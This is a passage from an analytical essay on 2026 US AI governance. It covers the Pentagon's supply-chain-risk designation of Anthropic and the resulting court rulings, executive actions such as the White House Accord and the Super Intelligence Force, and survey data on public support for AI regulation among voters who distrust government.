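Judge Rita Lin ruled on the California case on August 27. The 2010 law concerns the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a military system, and she held that a supplier does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. By then the government had stopped arguing that Anthropic could interfere with Claude after the military installed it, because the company has no access to it after installation. The government's remaining reason was that it no longer trusted Anthropic, which had criticized it in the press.

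Lin concluded that officials had punished Anthropic for its speech and given it no chance to respond beforehand. Her evidence included an email from Emil Michael, the under secretary whose memo had called the company "hostile". The day after the formal designation, he wrote to Anthropic's chief executive that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement. By April, agencies were discussing how to use Mythos, the company's new model.

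Four weeks after Lin's decision, a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the government. The panel applied the 2018 law, which, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Judge Gregory Katsas held that a company manipulates a model when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks, and that the company's motives are irrelevant. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported that the majority did not doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" and had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the other law.

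The judges also disagreed about what the company could do to the model. Lin stressed that Anthropic cannot change a copy of Claude that the military already has. The appeals court thought it enough that the company trains the model and could alter later versions, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Both statements can be true, but the majority's reasoning would apply to almost any software supplier, since almost any could alter a later version of its product. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she did not think Congress had meant to cover a contractor that is honest about its restrictions, ABC News reported in *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

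On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The government replied on November 18 that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

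### Whether this was ordinary purchasing

The administration's case is stronger than its social media posts suggest. Trump complained that a "woke company" wanted to dictate how the military fights. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to the radio station WFMD. If he was telling the truth, the dispute was mostly about who decides how the military uses AI.

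Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, words the point more carefully for the America First Policy Institute. He accepts that a company may criticize the government and refuse its business, but he thinks the military cannot depend on a critical supplier that keeps control over lawful uses of its product. Supporters of a small state can find this persuasive because they already accept defence as the government's job, and because voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's executives.

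This argument justifies ending the agreement. Lin agreed that the department was free to choose another supplier, and Anthropic had offered to help it switch. The argument also partly supports keeping Claude out of contractors' military work, since a contractor's software can fail mid-operation too. But it doesn't justify Hegseth's wider ban, under which a company that sells boots to the army could not have used Claude to write its advertisements. The government stopped defending the ban's legality in court but never withdrew the ban.

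Many supporters of limited government backed Anthropic. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the Cato Institute joined a supporting brief with two free-speech groups and the Electronic Frontier Foundation. Dean Ball signed another, and the Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation filed its own. These groups apparently worried more about letting officials punish a supplier than about a private veto.

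### The June order

Trump was due to sign an earlier version of the order on pre-release review on May 21, 2026. He withdrew hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks raised concerns, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Binary Breakaway's *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026) reported that Trump said he withdrew because he did not want to get in the way of the American lead in AI. Twelve days later he signed a weaker version in private.

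The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) cites the Constitution and the laws of the United States in general terms as its authority. A president needs little more than that to tell his own agencies to set up a voluntary scheme. According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency had 60 days to develop the classified tests and decide how capable a model must be to qualify. The order also directs the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Even a believer in a minimal state should accept that instruction, because it enforces existing laws against people who harm others.

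The order therefore compels officials but not developers. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) nevertheless calls it "voluntary in form", and Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) suggests that it could become a foundation for more substantial oversight. A developer considering refusal also has to take into account the export controls that the administration imposed on two Anthropic models the same month.

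A developer that gave in to informal pressure from officials and then sued would have to prove in court that they had coerced it, even though the order rules out licensing. The text that formally protects developers could therefore make such pressure harder to prove.

### A strong president, an accord and a task force

In September, when the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were calling for slower development, Trump rejected the idea of guardrails for AI. He wrote that the only one it needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", Axios reported. The statement has no legal effect. He may have meant only that existing presidential powers are enough and the country needs no new agency, which would be consistent with wanting fewer rules. But the statement conflicts with another principle of limited government, that rules should bind whoever holds office, since, as James Madison warned in *The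 Federalist*, "enlightened statesmen will not always be at the helm".

On September 29, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to accept outside auditors and board committees, to monitor their models for dangerous capabilities, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. The chief executive of Microsoft and the founder of Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign, according to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

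The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", imposes no legal duties and so needs no legal basis. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the government does not appoint the auditors or prescribe a testing method, and the companies will meet to write the standards themselves.

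A libertarian may like the accord because it is close to pure private governance, but it has two drawbacks even from her point of view. Six large companies will write standards that may later become law, and their smaller competitors have no formal say. The promises might also be enforceable. The Federal Trade Commission can take action against companies that deceive the public, and it has often done so when they broke their own privacy policies. It could try the same with a broken safety promise. The commission would decide whether to act, and a company on good terms with the White House might expect gentler treatment.

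On October 4, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its other leaders include Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, and Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic and then wrote the memo against it. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Bessent.

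Trump's "Super Intelligence Force" reports to him and his chief of staff. It has 120 days to recommend what role the government should play, and it will look at how officials could use their existing powers to respond better to AI incidents, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026). El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* reported that the announcement did not say what authority the force has, and that nothing published by early October gave it a part in enforcing the accord.

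So far, the task force compels nobody and has made no decision that anyone could contest. Outsiders may also struggle to find out what it does. The federal law that requires advisory committees to meet in public exempts those made up entirely of government employees. In 1993 an appeals court held that a White House task force of senior officials, set up by Ronald Reagan to reduce regulation, did not have to release its records under the Freedom of Information Act.

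The choice of leaders has a reasonable explanation. Hostile governments are among the actors most likely to misuse AI, and Clayton used to run the agency that regulates financial markets. But people who fear tyranny have reason to be uneasy when the head of the intelligence agencies coordinates policy on a technology that could make surveillance much cheaper.

### How extraordinary the measures were

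Narayanan and Kapoor's three marks can be applied to everything here except Trump's remark about guardrails, which is not a measure.

| Measure | Precautionary? | Restricts people not responsible? | Bypasses normal lawmaking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| British institute, 2023 | Yes | No: developers could refuse | Yes, though it had no powers that needed a law |
| AI Action Plan, 2025 | Mostly no: it aimed to remove rules | No | No: repealing a rule still requires the usual procedure |
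| Hegseth's ban on contractors | Yes, on his stated reasons | Yes: thousands of companies with no part in the dispute | Yes: no statute allowed it |
| Designation under the 2018 law | Yes | Yes: contractors must stop using Claude in defence work | Partly: Congress passed the law, but Hegseth claimed urgency and acted at once |
| Order on pre-release review, June 2026 | Yes | Slightly | Yes |
| White House Accord | Yes | No: it covers only companies that signed | Yes, though it has no legal force |
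| Super Intelligence Force | Too early to say | Not so far | Too early to say |

Only Hegseth's ban fully has all three marks. The MONITOR Act's licensing system, which the administration's supporters would probably call heavy-handed, has two. The ban would have punished a company for keeping restrictions on what its model could do. It was not meant to prevent the kind of AI disaster that worries supporters of licensing.

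The marks don't cover everything that was wrong with the ban. Lin found that officials had retaliated against a critic, and a measure can be retaliatory even if it responds to real harm, restricts only the person responsible and follows from a properly enacted law. The accord scores as badly on lawmaking, the third mark, as the ban does, although it forces nobody to do anything. That mark is therefore more informative when a measure also has one of the others.

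### Whether avoiding statutes gives officials more discretion

A government that refuses to pass general rules for AI may end up with more discretion over particular companies. When it wants something from a developer, it has no rule to apply, so it uses contracts, designations and pressure. Officials choose which companies to use these on and need not announce their criteria beforehand.

Much of the American record fits this hypothesis. In 2026 the administration wanted early access to new models and unrestricted military use of existing ones, and no statute required developers to provide either. It sought early access through a review whose framework it has not published, and unrestricted use by threatening one company. The talks about equity stakes followed the same pattern. A statute would have had to state the duty in advance and apply it to Anthropic and its competitors alike. It would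 also have been harder to change than the June order, which lost much of its force in twelve days after one adviser objected.

Britain's government also avoided legislation, but ministers did not punish developers that withheld their models. They may not have wanted to, and they had little leverage, because most frontier developers are American and the British state is a small customer for them. The American government buys far more and licenses exports, so a request from its officials carries an implied threat.

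Supporters of regulation have also relied on discretion. Biden's administration obtained voluntary safety commitments from 15 companies in 2023, and it stretched the Defense Production Act to cover its reporting rule. A law on frontier AI might not have prevented the Anthropic dispute, which was about the terms on which the military buys software.

The two designations are better evidence, because Hegseth made them on the same day against the same company for the same conduct. The government lost under the law that requires an adversary and won under the law that covers any person who might "manipulate" a product. Different judges heard the cases, so the wording may not be the only reason for the different outcomes. But although both laws are Acts of Congress, the second left the Secretary far more discretion and restrains officials very little.

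The broad reading could also weaken private alternatives to regulation. It may allow the government to act against American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its aims, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*. Seventeen former national-security officials told the appeals court that no company can promise to develop AI safely if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes may lead to a designation, MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reported. If one of Ball's private certifiers required developers to train their models to refuse certain surveillance tasks, a developer that complied could lose its defence business, even if the government had passed no rules about AI.

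The hypothesis is therefore too simple. Avoiding statutes increases a government's discretion where it already has a lot of leverage over the companies, and passing a statute reduces that discretion only if the wording is narrow. Congress could narrow the 2018 law by requiring evidence of hostile intent, or by requiring the Secretary to hear from an American company before acting against it. Such an amendment would take a power away from the state without placing a duty on any developer, so a supporter of limited government who opposes new AI laws in general would have good reason to vote for it.

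## What voters who distrust government say about AI

Members of Congress would have to pass such an amendment or any other AI law, and they answer to voters. Many American voters who say they distrust the government also want it to regulate AI.

### Conservative in general, liberal in particular

Political scientists have known about this kind of mismatch since the 1960s. In *The Political Beliefs of Americans* (1967), Lloyd Free and Hadley Cantril reported surveys from 1964. Some questions were general, such as whether the federal government interferes too much in state and local matters. Others concerned particular programmes, such as federal aid to schools and medical care for the elderly. Half of Americans gave conservative answers to the general questions, but about two-thirds gave liberal answers on the programmes. Nearly a quarter did both.

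Christopher Ellis and James Stimson found the same pattern decades later in *Ideology in America* (2012). They argue that many people call themselves conservative because they associate the word with religion or traditional family life, not because they want the government to do less. A self-described conservative who wants strict AI rules may therefore never have been committed to limited government.

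The mismatch appears in views on regulation as well as spending. In a February 2012 Pew survey, 52% of Americans said that government regulation of business usually does more harm than good. Yet about half wanted stricter rules on food production, and about half wanted stricter environmental rules. These views can be consistent, since someone may think most rules are useless but food rules are worth having. The wording may also affect people's answers, because they may think of paperwork when they hear "regulation" but of a sick child when they hear "food safety".

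If AI is an ordinary case, people who dislike regulation in general should support AI rules about as much as they support rules on food or medicines. AI would be an unusual case if people who oppose those other rules still supported rules on AI. To find out, researchers would have to ask the same people about both, and the published results of the main surveys on AI regulation do not include such a comparison.

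### What the surveys found

*Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, reports on a nationally representative survey of 1,330 adult citizens conducted between February 17 and March 20, 2026. In the survey, 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI. The share was 77% among Democrats and 53% among Republicans. Even among people who expected AI to have a very positive effect on the country, 43% said the same.

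Very few people thought the government had gone too far. The tables in Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) show that only 7% of Republicans said "too much", while 38% said "about the right amount". The centre repeated the question in June and July with 1,320 people, most of whom had answered the first time. This time 68% said "too little", including 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans, but the overall rise was small enough to be chance. The share of independents who said "too little" in the first survey is 72% in the press release but 61% in the later tables, so neither figure is safe to use.

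The question does not specify a kind of AI or rule. A parent worried about chatbots and a scientist worried about pathogens would both answer "too little". So would someone who thinks the government has done nothing and wants only a light disclosure requirement.

The AI Policy Institute, a research group in Washington, asked 1,007 likely voters about more specific policies on June 10 and 11, 2026. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that these voters preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and a required government review of advanced models to a voluntary one by 65% to 22%. Only 16% wanted to bar states from regulating AI.

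These figures need more caution than Annenberg's. The AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* (2026) describes the institute's mission as educating people about the "urgent need for public oversight of AI", and the institute has a sister organization that lobbies for AI policy. The institute wrote the questions itself and used an online panel that people volunteer to join. Weighting can make such a panel match the country on age or education, but the volunteers may still think differently from everyone else. In 2023 the institute paid the pollster YouGov to repeat some of its questions and got similar results, which is mildly reassuring about the panel but does not test the wording.

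The party differences were small. AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) shows that 82% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans chose mandatory standards over no regulation. In AI Policy Institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026), 70% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans preferred required review. Despite Republican leaders' efforts to preempt state regulation, only 20% of Republicans would bar it, compared with 16% of Democrats and 11% of independents.

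### How the wording changes the answer

Support for government oversight in the institute's survey ranged from 59% to 78%, depending on the question. The 78% preferred requiring safety measures, to stop people from using AI to create bioweapons and to stop AI from escaping human control, over leaving developers without further rules and making users responsible for anything illegal. The question included no drawbacks of requiring safety measures. Neither option would have suited a libertarian who wants courts to hold developers liable for the damage they cause.

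The 59% came from a question about government testing for national-security risks. Respondents were told that critics think testing could give the government too much influence over private companies and slow American AI development. The lower figure could mean that these objections persuaded some people, but the two questions also describe different policies. AI Policy Institute says it used split samples, in which randomly chosen groups answer different versions of a question. But about 1,007 people answered each of the six questions on testing, review and standards for which it gives party figures. The same people therefore answered several similar questions in a row, and the earlier questions may have influenced their later answers. Eight days after Trump had signed an order on safety review, one question described White House officials as "considering" one.

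Support for a ban depends heavily on the alternative. When asked to choose between no regulation and a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, 63% of respondents chose the ban and 17% chose no regulation. Only 21% chose the ban when the alternative was mandatory standards. Activists who want to stop AI and companies that don't could each quote one of these results as evidence that Americans agree with them. Most respondents probably wanted some control over AI and chose the least drastic option that provided it.

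Agreement was highest for statements that few people would reject. In the institute's survey, 86% agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed "off switch". *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that eight in ten Americans want the government to prioritize protecting workers and keeping AI under human control. Questions like these show what people want when they don't have to weigh any drawbacks. Some people also tend to agree with whatever statement an interviewer reads to them.

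Republicans and Democrats disagree more about international cooperation on AI than about protecting the public from it. Fox News (2026) reported a poll of 1,002 registered voters, conducted from May 15 to 18. By 80% to 19%, voters said AI rules should put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation, including 77% of Republicans. But 51% wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries on AI, and 49% wanted it to act independently. Six in ten Democrats favoured coordination, while six in ten Republicans favoured acting independently.

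The AI Policy Institute asked about the same subject a month later, and Republicans favoured shared safety standards by 49% to 33%. In its question, the institute compared the standards to agreements on nuclear technology and aviation, but also warned that they might give foreign governments influence over American companies. Fox had made people choose between cooperation and independence, a word that appeals to many Republicans.

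An earlier poll provides another comparison. Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues (2025), in *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, found in April 2025 that 58% of Americans wanted the government to regulate AI strictly. The gap between the parties varies a great deal across these surveys:

| Survey | View | Democrats | Republicans | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eichen and colleagues, April 2025 | The government should regulate AI strictly | 66% | 54% | 12 |
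| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March 2026 | The government has done too little | 77% | 53% | 24 |
| Fox News, May 2026 | Protecting the public comes before innovation | 83% | 77% | 6 |
| Fox News, May 2026 | The US should coordinate with other countries | About 60% | About 40% | About 20 |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Mandatory standards are better than no regulation | 82% | 77% | 5 |
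| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | The government should test models for security risks | 56% | 65% | −9 |

The AI Policy Institute calls partisan differences "negligible", which is true of its main questions but not of Annenberg's. One likely reason is that Annenberg asked people to judge what the government had done, while the other questions mostly concern what it should do. With Trump in office, a Republican who answers "too little" to Annenberg's question is criticizing his own side.

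Republican and Democratic voters may also differ little on AI because party leaders have not yet given them a clear position to follow. In July 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy. When Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris would have done better than Trump in eight policy areas, Republicans and Democrats differed least on AI regulation. They still differed by 65 points, so people fall back on party loyalty when a question names politicians. Republican support for AI rules could shrink if Democrats in the new Congress make those rules their own cause.

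### Wanting rules from a government they doubt

Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) measures distrust more directly. Pew asked people how much confidence they had in the government to regulate AI effectively, and in companies to develop and use it responsibly. These are the shares with little or no confidence in 2024, when Biden was president, and in February 2026:

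| Little or no confidence in | Group | 2024 | 2026 | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The government | Republicans | 70% | 61% | −9 |
| The government | Democrats | 54% | 74% | +20 |
| Companies | Republicans | 60% | 53% | −7 |
| Companies | Democrats | 59% | 65% | +6 |

Republicans became less doubtful about the government and Democrats more doubtful, as we would expect if people's trust depends on whether their own party holds the White House. But each party's view of companies moved in the same direction as its view of the government, which suggests that something broader also changed. Subtracting the change for companies from the change for the government leaves 14 points for Democrats and only two for Republicans. So the evidence that trust in the regulator depends on who holds the White House is fairly good for Democrats and weak for Republicans.

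Even this calculation could mislead, because many technology executives have been friendly with Trump, and people's views of him may have influenced their views of the companies. Subtracting the change for companies would then remove part of the effect it is meant to isolate. Democrats may also doubt whether Trump's government wants to regulate AI, not whether it can. Pew has only two surveys, one before and one after a single change of president. A survey taken after a Democrat next becomes president would be a much better test.

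Pew's longer record on trust in the federal government as a whole supports the idea. Since the 1970s, supporters of the president's party have reported more trust. Republicans have often reacted more strongly than Democrats to a change of president, though on AI Democrats reacted more strongly. The pattern may be weaker in other countries. Christopher Anderson and Christine Guillory compared 11 European democracies in 1997 and found that supporters of losing parties were more satisfied with democracy where parties shared power.

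A believer in limited government should in principle distrust a regulator whoever is president. The fall in distrust among Republicans suggests that some of them mainly distrusted Biden's government. But 61% of Republicans still doubted that the government could regulate AI under a president most of them had voted for, so for many of them the distrust isn't only partisan.

Many people want more AI regulation from a government they doubt can do it well. In February 2026 surveys by Pew and Annenberg, 67% of the public doubted the government's ability to regulate AI and 65% thought it had done too little. If both figures describe the same public, at least 32% must hold both views, because the two figures add up to 132%. By the same arithmetic, at least 51% of Democrats and 14% of Republicans hold both. The true shares could be much higher, up to 53% among Republicans.

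Voters can reasonably distrust government and still want it to regulate AI if they trust companies even less, or if they think a clumsy regulator is better than none. Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* (2026) offers some evidence for the first explanation. In 2019, 58% of voters thought big government was the greater threat to the country's future and 35% thought big technology companies were. In June 2026, 52% named the technology companies and 47% the government. Republicans were about evenly split, while very conservative voters still chose the government by an 11-point margin.

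This change makes AI look different from the cases Free and Cantril described. Their respondents disliked government in general and liked particular programmes. Many voters now seem to have changed their general view too, because they are comparing the government with another powerful institution. However, the Fox question was about technology companies as a whole, so anger about social media may explain as much of the change as AI does.

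### Party and distrust of government

Most of these surveys report results by party, age and sex, but they don't show how people who want a smaller government answer questions about frontier AI. Party is a poor proxy for belief in limited government, since some Republicans want tariffs and a ban on AI companions for children, and some independents are libertarians.

Eichen and colleagues found that party had no significant effect on support for strict AI regulation after adjusting for ideology, race, education, gender, income and age. Political beliefs may still matter, because ideology was one of the adjustments. Republicans were 12 points less supportive than Democrats before the adjustment. If conservatives in both parties are less keen on regulation, adjusting for ideology would remove the party difference even though ideology was causing it. Eichen and colleagues did not report the size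 of ideology's effect in their article. Their measure of ideology may also have the weakness that Ellis and Stimson identified, which is that people who call themselves conservative often do not want a smaller government.

An older study, *What Governs Attitudes toward Artificial Intelligence Adoption and Governance?* (2023), measured something closer to anti-government belief. Matthew O'Shaughnessy and colleagues surveyed 3,524 American adults and found that individualism was an important influence on attitudes to AI. Researchers usually measure individualism partly by asking whether the government interferes too much in people's lives. But the survey predates ChatGPT and covered six uses of AI, so it is weak evidence about attitudes to frontier developers.

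Voters' views may also depend on which part of the government regulates AI. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 Americans in June 2018 and found that about half had at least a fair amount of confidence in the US military to develop AI, more than for most other institutions. Pew asked about "the U.S. government" as a whole, so respondents could not say that they trusted the armed forces but not the Commerce Department. Such differences in trust could explain why Republicans favoured testing for national-security risks more than Democrats did.

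That question also warned about government influence over private companies, and 28% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans opposed the testing. After allowing for the institute's weighting, the margin of error on this ten-point difference is about eight points, so the difference is probably real but could be small. The warning may have had no effect on the answers, because nobody was asked a version without it. If it did have an effect, it was apparently stronger on Democrats, perhaps because Trump would have held the power.

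A proper test would give randomly chosen groups slightly different proposals. One group might read that a licensing system would be free, and another that it would add $10 a month to the price of AI services. The proposals could also name different regulators, such as a federal agency, the military, a state government or a private auditor. Before mentioning AI, researchers would also ask everyone how much they want the government to do. None of the 2026 surveys described here did this, so they can't show how many committed supporters of small government would still back a proposal that specified a price and a regulator.

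### How much AI mattered in the 2026 elections

People can favour a policy without caring much about it, and very few Americans called AI the most important issue before the November 2026 midterms. It was the top issue for 1% of voters in Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026), and for fewer than 1% in an October New York Times poll cited in Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026). After the election, a Republican polling firm found that AI came last among the things that had driven people's votes, at 1% (Mills, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, 2026).

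In the exit polls, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor, which seems to conflict with this, but voters could name as many factors as they liked. AP's *Inflation, tariffs and a voter revolt* (2026) reports that in a survey of about 100,000 voters, nine in ten called the cost of living crucial or major, while only about a quarter called AI crucial. A voter who cared most about prices and somewhat about AI would therefore be counted in the 56%, but would have named another issue in the polls where 1% named AI.

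The local votes looked more decisive. Voters opposed data centres on 40 of 41 ballot measures, approving 27 restrictions and rejecting 13 proposals that would have helped construction. More than half of the measures were in Ohio, so they are not a fair sample of the country. Mills quotes the law professor Nathaniel Persily, who saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas in these votes.

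Voters may oppose a local data centre without wanting more regulation of AI. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (The Conversation, 2026) describes an August 2026 survey of 1,000 adults in which 65% opposed having a data centre in their community, as did 52% of Republicans. Asked to explain their views, 28% of respondents mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility bills. Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI or the industry. Annenberg's two surveys also suggest that these are separate issues. From the first survey to the second, opposition to local data centres rose by 12 points, while the share wanting more AI regulation barely changed.

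Supporters of limited government can accept the local votes more easily than a national law. The Cato Institute regrets the hostility to data centres but thinks local communities should decide, even when they reject them. It objects to Sanders using the local results to argue for a national ban.

It is harder to tell whether the issue changed who won. The Conversation found that opponents of data centres were more likely to support Democratic candidates, even after accounting for party and ideology. But some people may have turned against data centres because candidates they already liked campaigned against them. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) argues that the backlash hurt Trump's party, but acknowledges that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertisements tended to do worse than those who didn't. It attributes this to Republican candidates also turning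 against data centres, which left Democrats little to gain by mentioning them.

CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that most Republicans opposed a data centre in their area but still voted mainly for Republican candidates. Few voters make limited government or AI their top priority. In Navigator Research's *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026), a May poll of 1,500 likely voters in competitive districts, 6% said Congress's top priority should be reining in government overreach, and 1% said it should be AI. A Republican member of Congress could therefore probably vote either way on a federal AI regulator without losing many supporters, at least until a disaster or a well-known dispute makes more of them care about the result.
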